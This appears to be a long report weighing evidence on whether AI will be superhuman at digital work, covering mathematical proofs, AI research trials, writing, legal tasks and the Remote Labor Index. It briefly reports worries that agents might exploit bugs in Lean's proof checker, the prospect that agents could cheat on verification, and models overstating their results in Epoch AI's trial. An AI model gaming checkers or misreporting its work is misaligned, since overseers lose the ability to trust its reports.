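For coding, the most convincing test would use new software with no old version to copy. Several clients who can't program could each describe what they need to an AI and, separately, to a team of developers working without AI. The clients and independent engineers would then judge both versions without knowing who made them, and ask for changes a few months later to see how well each version adapts. If the AI's software was clearly better in most cases and had no more serious bugs than the developers' software, it would be reasonable to call AI superhuman at ordinary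 software development. To meet the strict reading, the AI would have to do as well against the best teams available.

One excellent team could refute the strict reading by making better software than the AI for two different clients. The broad reading would be very doubtful if maintainers of several large projects, reviewing changes without knowing who wrote them, still accepted typical professionals' changes more often than AI's. Coding has had more training effort and better automatic checks than most digital work, so if AI were still behind typical professionals there, it probably wouldn't have overtaken them nearly everywhere else.

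To compare them at security testing, AI and leading human teams should attack the same unfamiliar networks, with active defenders, and examine the same unfamiliar software. AI would count as superhuman if it got further into the networks without being noticed and found more confirmed serious flaws in the software, without raising more false alarms than the human teams. Irregular's elite challenges could provide the simplest way to refute the strict reading of Musk's forecast. That reading would be false if human specialists could solve one of the challenges at the end of 2027 and no AI could, even after its developers had time to prepare on similar systems, because people would still be better at one digital task.

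## Can AI do research better than researchers?

Research involves choosing a question, finding an idea, working it out through a proof or experiments, judging the results and writing them up. In mathematics and theoretical computer science, AI has recently found ideas and proofs that leading researchers had sought for decades. There is much less evidence that it beats them at the other steps. In two trials of open-ended research on AI, agents failed to reach human researchers' standard.

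### Old problems that AI has solved

The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that, apart from some trivial cases, a certain function equals zero only at points on a single line. If true, it would reveal a great deal about the pattern of the prime numbers, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their subject. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he and Claude had found together. Forecasters on Metaculus that July still expected a solution in the 2040s (Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

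Alpöge supplied the initial direction. Two very different ideas had worked well together in a simplified setting, and he led Claude to a similar setting for the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. For example, the proof needed a substitute for a tool that has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Claude proposed imitating the tool with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. A sum over a million numbers would need a chain of about a thousand lifts.

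Jarred Sumner, the programmer behind Bun, had earlier asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the problem. Anthropic reported in August that Claude had failed but made progress on a related question. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the function's non-trivial zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised that to 67.2%. Alpöge's expertise may explain why the later attempt succeeded, but the model may also have improved in between. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* calls the Riemann proof unusual among recent AI results because it seems to have needed an expert's guidance.

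People contributed less to refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has *n* variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions on three variables at a time, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find out whether any combination of values meets every condition. Trying all the combinations takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that no algorithm could do fundamentally better, so that for some fixed number *c* above zero, every algorithm would need at least 2^(*cn*) steps. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, OpenAI's algorithm needs roughly

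2^(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*))

steps. The exponent is *n* multiplied by a factor that shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below *cn* for any choice of *c*.

An internal Claude model had independently found a similar algorithm ten days before OpenAI's announcement. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the model produced 14 million tokens (short pieces of text) with no human input, and researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The discovery has no obvious practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's version tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. But the hypothesis is still false, because it was about puzzles of unlimited size.

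AI also supplied the main ideas for a new algorithm that finds a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest network that connects a set of points, such as towns that need cables. The algorithm, which Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published on 23 November, makes no random choices and takes time proportional to the size of the input. Researchers had wanted such an algorithm for decades. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes the three's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three verified, simplified and clarified the work.

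Google DeepMind's proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, released on 2 December, owes more to human guidance. The conjecture predicts how often different class groups occur. A class group measures how badly unique factorisation (the rule that 12, for example, breaks down into primes only as 2 × 2 × 3) fails in a larger number system. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided a team of agents that worked on the proof with an internal version of Gemini 4, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026).

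These examples are all successes, but AI fails at most open problems. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 of them, most from a single prompt. But Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it, so it must have failed at more than 3,300. People hadn't solved those problems either, so the failures don't show that people are better. But they give mathematicians many chances to refute the strict reading by solving a problem that no AI can solve at the end of 2027.

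### Whose questions and whose ideas?

People posed nearly all of these questions, often many years ago, and generations of mathematicians had already judged the famous ones worth solving. AI can at least choose among existing questions. Abramov, a self-described "math noob", asked Claude to pick an open problem about surreal numbers, a system that includes infinitely large numbers (*How I Vibed a Proof of Conway's Conjecture*, 2026). After a month of his free time, he had a computer-checked proof of a conjecture that John Conway made 50 years ago.

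Thinking of a new question that deserves years of work is harder than answering an existing one. It is also harder to test whether AI can do it, because the question's value may take years to become clear. Experts can miss good questions too. In August 2026 the fastest known method of multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers took about *n*^2.371 steps, and in October OpenAI reduced the exponent to 2.25. Gasarch wondered how long that record would last, but he admits in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that he never considered that anyone might prove 2.25 to be the best possible. OpenAI proved it in November, for a standard model of computation. If OpenAI's AI also thought of the question, that would be better evidence for Musk's forecast than another answer to an old question.

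It can also be hard to tell how much an AI's idea owes to people. In late 2026 an internal Anthropic model found faster algorithms for several basic problems, including finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. Two researchers had tried almost the same approach by 2023 but left it in their unpublished notes. When one of them gave those notes and two published papers to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, each model refuted a closely related set of conjectures in under half an hour. Without the notes, each failed in all three attempts. The human idea made the difference for these two models, although the internal model presumably found the approach by itself.

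Building on published work shouldn't count against AI, because mathematicians do it too. OpenAI's model used difficult mathematics developed by people when it disproved the unit distance conjecture in May, but the mathematician Tim Gowers thinks no human should get credit for the solution, Quanta Magazine reports. Credit is harder to assign for OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians exchanged rumours about the proof's origins before the announcement, and OpenAI denied all the allegations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

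### Turning proofs into code

Mathematicians accepted the Riemann proof quickly because computers had checked it. Someone first has to formalise a proof, which means writing it in a language such as Lean, so that a small program called the kernel can verify every step. Alpöge's proof is about 17 million lines long. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it a day after its release. Experts had already vetted the wording of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved the hypothesis exactly as worded there, and several checkers accepted the proof.

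AI has made such precautions more important. During 2026 models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers, and some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he hasn't seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. He still built a new checker, with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false result, and the community used it on the Riemann proof.

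People formalise long proofs slowly. Thomas Hales and a large team worked from 2003 to 2014 to formalise his proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. AI is now clearly much faster, which matters for the bet between Marcus and Brundage because one of its ten tasks is to formalise 20 papers from different areas of mathematics without an error. The Riemann proof is only indirect evidence that AI can do this, because Alpöge and Claude could shape their own argument to suit Lean, whereas the bet requires AI to fill in steps that other authors left out. Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Voss mentions in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Riemann Hypothesis Proof Using Claude* (2026), is probably closer to the task, since people had already written a proof of it.

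Steps that people find easy enough to leave out of a proof can be hard to formalize. *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow's post on Computational Complexity, discusses a well-known proof that relies on a computer being able to combine a few simple operations quickly. Fortnow had thought this too obvious to mention in his own explanation, but it is very complicated to prove in Lean. Before the post appeared, OpenAI released a Lean proof of a major result in the same area, and Fortnow added that readers should perhaps ignore what he had written.

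AI can probably do the bet's mathematics task already, or will be able to by the end of 2027. Marcus counted roughly zero tasks solved in September, before the Riemann proof. Only a real attempt at the 20 papers would confirm that AI can do the mathematics task.

### Judging and explaining results

AI helps find mistakes in other people's work. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The problems were no surprise, because Masullo had described the draft as far from ready, but human referees can take months to read a much shorter paper.

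Explaining a result is a different skill from proving it. Alpöge released only code because written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and experts could make no sense of his own short outline. In *After the heroes* (2026), McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Two days after the release, Rubinstein posted *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a 265-page draft guide he wrote with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. It relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't fully prove.

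Readers also complained about the writing in OpenAI's October papers. Fortnow replies in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that people often write unclear proofs too, especially in early versions, and he thinks Claude writes up results better than OpenAI's model. But soon after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs, and Fortnow recommends O'Donnell's to anyone who wants to understand the argument.

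De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people understanding they can share, and that the AI proofs don't. Most people would still call a correct, fully checked argument a proof, and AI has helped settle a question that nobody had settled without it. But explaining a proof is digital work, so the complaint matters on the strict reading of Musk's forecast. If, at the end of 2027, mathematicians still learn more from the best human explanation than from the best AI one, AI won't be superhuman at that part of their job.

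### Two trials of open-ended research

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a better way to train AI. It compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently developed and the models hadn't seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results when they wrote them up.

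The trial shows that these models couldn't match a good human team at one digital task. It is weaker evidence of how they compare with typical researchers, because Epoch AI chose a human success for comparison, and most researchers with the same budget might also have failed to find anything as good. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

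Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided that problem by using two research questions from unpublished work. Agents did all the engineering. The original authors judged the two results and rejected both. Two questions make a very small sample, and people who have already worked on a question may be hard to please. It would be fairer to have independent experts compare the agents' papers with human papers on the same questions, without knowing which were which.

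AI can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis and still do badly in these trials, probably because mistakes are much less expensive in mathematics. The proof checker Lean can reject a wrong proof at little expense, but testing a new training method may take an expensive experiment, and a small improvement may be due to luck. Someone has to judge which ideas are worth the money, and results on METR's judgment tasks suggest that models are weaker at that.

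### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic reports the largest effects. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. METR estimated a twofold speed-up and thought it came mostly from AI's help. It based this estimate on internal data and a comparison with March 2024 to October 2025. Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

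Google DeepMind reported in October that its internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and investment, according to Decrypt. A few weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

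OpenAI's claim to have an automated research intern is about which tasks an agent can do, so it could be true even if OpenAI's models were improving no faster than before. An intern is also well short of a superhuman researcher, and OpenAI's target for a fully automated AI researcher is March 2028, after Musk's deadline.

These reports disagree partly because they measure different things. Suppose coding takes half the time in a research project, and planning and waiting for experiments take the other half. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 55% as long as before, so research speeds up by a factor of only 1.8. Even instant coding would only double the pace. A company could therefore have AI write nearly all its code and still see little change in how fast its models improve.

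The companies may also really differ, since some may have better models or give agents more freedom. It is hard to separate AI's contribution from the effects of bigger computers and larger budgets, so METR and Google DeepMind could reasonably explain similar improvements differently.

None of these figures shows that AI is a better researcher than people, because people in these laboratories still set goals and supervise the work. The figures are more useful for predicting what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. If research has become twice as fast, the failures in the Epoch AI and Kirgis trials may soon be out of date.

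### Laboratory and field science

In laboratory and field science, Musk's forecast covers only the digital work, such as choosing experiments, predicting results, analysing measurements and writing papers.

Prediction is the easiest of these skills to test. Since 1994, entrants in a contest called CASP have predicted the shapes of proteins before laboratories published their measurements. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won by a wide margin, and many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory results. The other entrants used software too, so this was mainly a contest between programs. But the same method could compare AI with people in other sciences, as long as both sides made their predictions before anyone released the results.

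To test whether AI chooses experiments better than experienced scientists do, organisers could give both the same records and budget. Technicians would carry out the experiments without knowing who chose which, and independent judges would compare what each set revealed. The records would have to include things a scientist normally notices in person, such as cells that look unhealthy, to keep the comparison fair.

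With a verdict due in June 2028, such a trial would have time for many experiments on bacteria but not for most studies of ageing or forests. In the slower fields, judges would have to assess proposed experiments without seeing results, which would be less reliable because experts often disagree about which proposal is better.

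## How could superhuman writing and legal work be recognised?

No computer can reliably check whether a short story is moving or a legal brief is persuasive, so people have to judge them, and people disagree. Two editors may want opposite changes to the same chapter. The best work is also rare, so a test made up of ordinary examples will include hardly any of it. AI could win such a test easily and still be worse than the best writers, whom it must beat under the strict reading of Musk's forecast.

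### Blind comparisons and win rates

The usual method is a blind pairwise comparison. A person and an AI get the same assignment, and a judge reads both results without knowing which is which and picks the better one. Judges find this easier than giving marks. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, includes figures from *JudgmentBench* (2026), in which lawyers assessed AI answers deliberately produced at three levels of quality. The lawyers' rankings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true order when they compared answers in pairs, but only 0.15 when they marked answers against a list of criteria, where 1 would be a perfect match.

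Hiding whether a text came from a person or an AI prevents prejudice from affecting the result. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports that readers rated the same writing 6.2% lower on average when they knew AI was involved. *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable effect with very short stories, so the prejudice may be weak, but removing the names is easy. Stopping judges from finding out for themselves is harder. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 named the right AI company for 971 of 973 texts, so a judge with access to a good model could easily discover which text was the AI's.

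AI models can't yet replace the human judges either. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but an AI judge scored them 310 for overall usefulness on the Elo rating scale used in chess, compared with 2,490 for GPT-5.2's reviews. Taken literally, that gap means a human-written review would win about one in 280,000 comparisons with a GPT-5.2 review.

The AI's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, and 50% means parity. With *n* independent comparisons, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1/√*n*, which is ten percentage points for 100 comparisons and five for 400. A 60% win rate could mean that the AI wins six times in ten against every writer, or that it always beats the weaker writers and always loses to the best 40%, so the win rate alone doesn't show how many writers the AI is better than. It also doesn't measure how much better the winner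 was. An AI would have a 90% win rate if it wrote slightly clearer letters than a solicitor nine times out of ten and gave a client the wrong court date in the tenth.

### Short fiction and journalism

The choice of judges can reverse the result. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang and Margaret Atwood, in excerpts of up to 450 words. They gave the same instructions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared the excerpts blind.

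The paper gives most of its results as odds ratios, which can sound more dramatic than win rates. If AI's win rate is *w*, the odds ratio is (*w* / (1 − *w*))². The trained writers' ratio for quality was 0.13, which the paper describes as about an eightfold preference for human work. At that ratio, AI won about 27% of their votes. The table converts all the ratios to win rates.

| Judges | Quality, instructions only | Quality, fine-tuned | Style, instructions only | Style, fine-tuned |
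|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 27% | 58% | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | 57% | 70% | 51% | 80% |

When the AI had not been fine-tuned, trained writers clearly preferred the human excerpts and general readers preferred the AI's. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) looked at the reasons judges gave. General readers mostly praised clarity and flow, while the writers discussed features such as narrative voice, imagery and the inner lives of characters. General readers also hardly agreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on quality was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers.

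Chakrabarty and Dhillon give more lopsided figures for the same kind of comparison. Experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and AI writing in 62% after it. Taking the majority vote of three independent judges with the win rates in the table would give almost exactly these results. If they counted this way, their judges' preferences were no stronger than those in the table, and any comparison between two studies needs to account for whether each counted individual votes or majorities.

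The models in this experiment date from 2024, so current ones may do much better without fine-tuning. In a *New York Times* quiz in March 2026, readers compared passages by Claude Opus 4.5 with passages by five well-known writers, including Cormac McCarthy and Hilary Mantel. According to SmarterX, more than 86,000 people took part and 54% preferred the AI's passages. That many votes leave little doubt about what those readers preferred, but the quiz used only a handful of passages, each a few sentences long, so it is weak evidence about other writing by Claude or the five writers.

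General readers have reached similar verdicts on complete stories. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words, four by AI and four by established authors. According to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, 964 voters preferred the AI's. In *Bot or not*, a study from Villanova University, 1,498 adults each read either a human story or one by ChatGPT, and those who read ChatGPT's rated it better and more absorbing. Another 905 people did no better than chance at telling which was which.

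The writer Ben Mauk reasonably asks why nearly all such tests use short excerpts that imitate particular authors. Imitation suits a model trained on everything an author published, and a writer told to sound like Margaret Atwood can't show how she would write in her own voice. A 450-word passage also doesn't need a plot.

There is less evidence about journalism. In *Data Journalist Agent* (2026), 53 reviewers gave an AI agent's data articles an average score of 4.21, compared with 3.38 for human ones. The agent did clearly better than *The Economist* but only about as well as *The Pudding*, a site known for elaborate visual essays. Its biggest lead was in transparency. The paper attributes that lead to a feature that shows where each sentence's information came from, and a magazine could add the same feature without improving its writing.

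### Novels, screenplays and obituaries

Human writers seem to do better on longer texts. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine* (2026), 15 keen readers compared human and AI translations of 8,000-word excerpts from novels. When reading closely, they preferred the human version in 522 of 772 judgments (68%). The AI's quality also varied more within a book, which might not show on a single page but would annoy someone reading the whole novel.

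In comments collected by *AutoFiction*, a platform that hosts 41 AI-generated books, readers found interesting ideas and descriptions, but also repetition, weak dialogue and incoherent stories. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) blame part of the problem on how companies train chatbots. Chatbots are meant to be honest, direct and helpful, but a novel may need a narrator who lies. Their company trained a model on about 6,000 old novels and reports that it wrote better than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but they still list consistency over long texts as a problem.

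Sales are another kind of evidence. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran AI-detection software on 14,419 genre novels, nearly all self-published. Novels with more than a quarter AI text made up 20% of the titles but only 12.1% of sales, and 10% of the best-selling 5%. A few sold very well, including one that sold 80,431 copies. Buyers evidently don't mind AI text much, or don't notice it. But sales also depend on covers, prices and advertising, and people may have rewritten large parts of these books.

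The bet between Marcus and Brundage covers whether AI can write Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human involvement. The prizes that AI-assisted work already wins are much weaker evidence of superhuman writing. Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* reports that Japan's Hoshi award received 2,107 entries in 2026, 491 of them partly AI-created, and that three of the four winners in its general division had used AI. The author of the top story apparently used it only to name a fictional disease. France's new Prix Pascal won't test unaided AI either, because it requires authors to write with AI (The Straits Times, *New literary prize launched for books ‘written with AI’*, 2026).

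Originality may be the hardest part of the Pulitzer task. *StoryScope* (2026) compared human stories with ones that five models wrote from the same 10,272 prompts. The models made similar choices about plot and character, which set them apart from people even after the researchers edited the stories for style. A reader can't see this similarity by comparing one AI story with one human story, but she would notice it after reading twenty AI stories, and a prize jury reads far more than that.

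Only small studies have tested AI screenwriting. In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), five readers, including a professional screenwriter, compared AI and human scripts for 15 episodes adapted from novels. They preferred the human script 47 times and the AI's 21 times, with seven ties. Some complained that the AI's dialogue was "too literary" or didn't sound like speech. Since the AI lost by this much even when a novelist had supplied the story, AI is probably not close to winning an Oscar for an original screenplay.

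Obituaries should be much easier. They are short, and AI has done best at short pieces. The bet also requires them only to be as good as those in the *New York Times*, not better than any person's. Fact-checkers can trace every statement to a source. The hard part is finding facts that nobody has published. A good obituary writer learns these by phoning the family, and an AI would have to do those interviews equally well to beat that writer.

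### Tests with lawyers as the comparison group

By July 2025, AI had outscored ordinary lawyers on one test of legal research. The testing company Vals AI put 200 questions about American law to three specialist AI products, ChatGPT, and lawyers from a US firm. The lawyers had two weeks and could use any tools except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers blind. According to Vals AI's *VLAIR*, the AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

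The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question, particularly where the answer required context or judgment. They also gave shorter answers, and may have lost marks for omitting points on the marking list even when a client would have preferred the shorter answer. JudgmentBench's results suggest that this kind of marking can be a poor guide to quality. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, and at least one major vendor did, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025).

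Vals AI's overall scores are a safer guide than its more impressive figures for winning margins. It reports that AI beat the lawyers on 75% of questions, by an average of 31 points, and that where the lawyers did better, they won by an average of only nine. If those margins covered all the questions, AI would have been about 21 points ahead overall, but it was actually five to nine points ahead.

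In Vals AI's first report, from February 2025, lawyers beat the AI tools at redlining (marking changes on a contract) and at research in EDGAR, the US database of company filings. AI did better on easy tasks and worse on those that needed complex reasoning, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. Those tools are long out of date, so today's might well win at redlining too.

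Newer tests rarely include lawyers as competitors. *Thomson* (2026) describes a blind comparison with 2,009 legal tasks, but the experts were choosing between AI systems. Only 6% of the tasks were drafting, and 43% were research and questions. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), the human competitor was a single junior lawyer. Beating one junior is very weak evidence about typical lawyers, let alone the best. OpenAI's GDPval does have experienced professionals as competitors, and it includes legal tasks.

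### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers keep filing documents that cite cases an AI model made up, because nobody checked the citations. The scholar Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about such filings. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 such US decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 by early October.

These figures can't show whether AI is inventing cases more or less often than before, because lawyers use AI far more than they did in 2024, and opponents and judges have learned to look for fake citations. Court decisions also come months after the filings. In November 2026, for example, a Delaware judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers over a brief from the previous year, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Measuring the error rate requires a controlled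 test. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found rates of 17% to 33% in specialist research tools, but current tools may be much better.

The bet requires persuasive briefs with no invented cases, and even rare errors add up across a brief's citations. If a brief cites 30 cases and each has a 1% chance of being invented, about 26% of such briefs will contain at least one invented case. To keep 95% of them free of invented cases, the AI could invent no more than about one citation in 600.

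An agent can probably reach that standard by looking up every case in a legal database before it finishes. Other mistakes are harder to catch. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* also lists altered quotations and page references that don't support the point. A brief could meet the literal terms of the bet by citing only real cases, yet misdescribe half of them. The bet's judges shouldn't count such a brief as persuasive, because no competent lawyer would.

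### What else lawyers do

Musk's forecast covers research, drafting, contract review and advising a client by video, but not courtroom advocacy. A fair test could still include preparing questions for a cross-examination, because that work is digital.

Winning a client's trust is partly a digital skill, even if some clients will only confide in a human. A good divorce lawyer can tell from a pause on the phone that her client hasn't mentioned a bank account, and she knows how to ask about it. To be superhuman at legal work, an AI would have to be better than she is at noticing the omission and asking about it.

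Rules on licensing and liability limit who may do legal work, not how well AI can do it. A court can fine a lawyer or remove her from a case for relying on a false citation, but it can't do either to a model. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) asked lawyers to assess separately whether chatbots' advice got the law right and whether the service met professional standards. A test of Musk's forecast should do the same, because correct advice can still be poor service if it ignores what the client can afford.

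### Better than typical professionals, worse than the best?

There is a good case that AI already beats typical professionals at writing short, well-specified documents. In mid-2025 it beat practising lawyers at answering legal research questions, and general readers have repeatedly preferred its short fiction to work by trained or even famous writers. The models in these tests were all weaker than today's. Most professional writing is also more like a clear answer to a legal question than like a novel, and most of its readers aren't critics.

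But these tests don't show that AI matches the best professionals. The lawyers in Vals AI's test were meant to represent average lawyers. Trained writers preferred AI's fiction only after the models were fine-tuned, and by a modest margin on quality. AI has also done worse than people in the few tests of longer work, although some of those tests used weaker models than today's. AI is probably better than typical professionals at work of a page or two and worse than the best at anything the length of a book, but nobody has tested the newest models on both.

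A single blind trial in late 2027 could test both claims. Organisers would set 200 writing assignments, such as an obituary or a short story, and 200 legal ones, such as a contract to redline or a brief in a real dispute. In each field, a typical professional and a leading one would both do every assignment, under supervision so that neither could secretly use AI. The AI would work alone. Fact-checkers would first check every text, and any with an invented case or source would lose automatically. Three specialists working without AI tools, such as retired judges for the briefs, would then compare each pair of texts and decide by majority.

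In each field, AI would need to win at least 115 of the 200 comparisons with typical professionals to be ahead with 95% confidence. Winning that many would support the broad reading for short documents. If the leading professionals won at least 115 of their comparisons with AI, the strict reading would be false. If AI also beat the leading group, any member who won most of their own comparisons should get a second set of assignments.

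Books need a separate, smaller trial. Publishers could supply 20 novels they had accepted but not yet released, so that the critics judging them wouldn't recognise them. Half a dozen critics could then read each one alongside an AI novel written from the same short premise. Either side would need to win 15 of the 20 comparisons. The critics should read all 20 AI novels before voting, because the sameness StoryScope found would be easy to miss after reading only one.

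## Can AI deliver design and other paid projects as well as professionals?

Besides written work such as novels and legal briefs, clients pay for videos, floor plans, 3D models and games. In November 2026 the best AI system tested on such projects matched a human freelancer on about two in five of them, up from one in 40 a year earlier. Both figures come from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training models. The index is probably the best available test of whether AI can do a whole paid job.

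### Where the projects come from

For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues hired 358 freelancers on Upwork, a site where clients post jobs, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They added a few dozen projects they had commissioned or found elsewhere online, and kept 240 projects in total. Each includes a written brief, any files needed for the work, and the professional's finished version.

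Half of the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours. The average was 28.9 hours, and the longest took 450. The median price was $200, though one project cost $22,500. The freelancers reported these figures themselves, so they are approximate.

Much of the work is video, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio, architecture and games. One client wanted five short animations to advertise a pair of earbuds, and another wanted a browser game in which falling objects merge. The benchmark covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that require a team or conversations with the client, which probably makes the benchmark easier for AI than freelance work as a whole. But they also left out most commercial writing because AI could already do many of those projects, which makes the benchmark harder.

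### How judges compare the work

An agent gets the brief and the files, and is not allowed to ask questions. In the first tests it also had tools for generating images, speech and video, and could spend up to $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Three trained evaluators then compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether it meets the brief as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

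Evaluators in this comparison know which version is human because they use it as the reference, whereas the comparisons of stories and legal answers were blind. Knowing this may make some of them harder on the AI. But they are told to overlook any minor fault in the AI's work that the professional's version shares, and when two of the researchers rechecked a sample of 50 projects, they found none that the evaluators had wrongly failed.

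AI can't yet replace these evaluators. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge that the group had adjusted to agree with people's overall verdict on earlier models. The judge then ranked the models in roughly the right order, but it passed 17.9% of the work by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. A verdict on Musk's forecast should therefore use only automation rates from human evaluators.

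### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The highest score in October 2025 was 2.5%, by an agent called Manus. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The table shows some of the scores in between and roughly how many of the 240 projects each represents.

| System | Reported by | Automation rate | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|---|
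| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 1.7% | 4 |
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | July 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about 21% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | about 21% | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

With 240 projects, the latest score has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so Fable 5.2's lead over the two models at 21% is not due to chance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, considers this result alone enough to show that the model can handle tasks that AI previously could not.

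Fable 5's initial score was 16.1%, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026). That score covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test. Even if the model had failed all 22 remaining projects, it would have scored 14.6%, well ahead of any other model at the time.

### Why clients would reject the rest

Many of the early failures were crude. In about 400 evaluations, Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 46% of the agents' work, missing parts in 36%, corrupt or unusable files in 18%, and inconsistencies in 15%. Some work had several of these faults. One agent made an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and others drew a house whose appearance changed between views. The successes included sound effects for a retro game, logos, advertisements and interactive charts.

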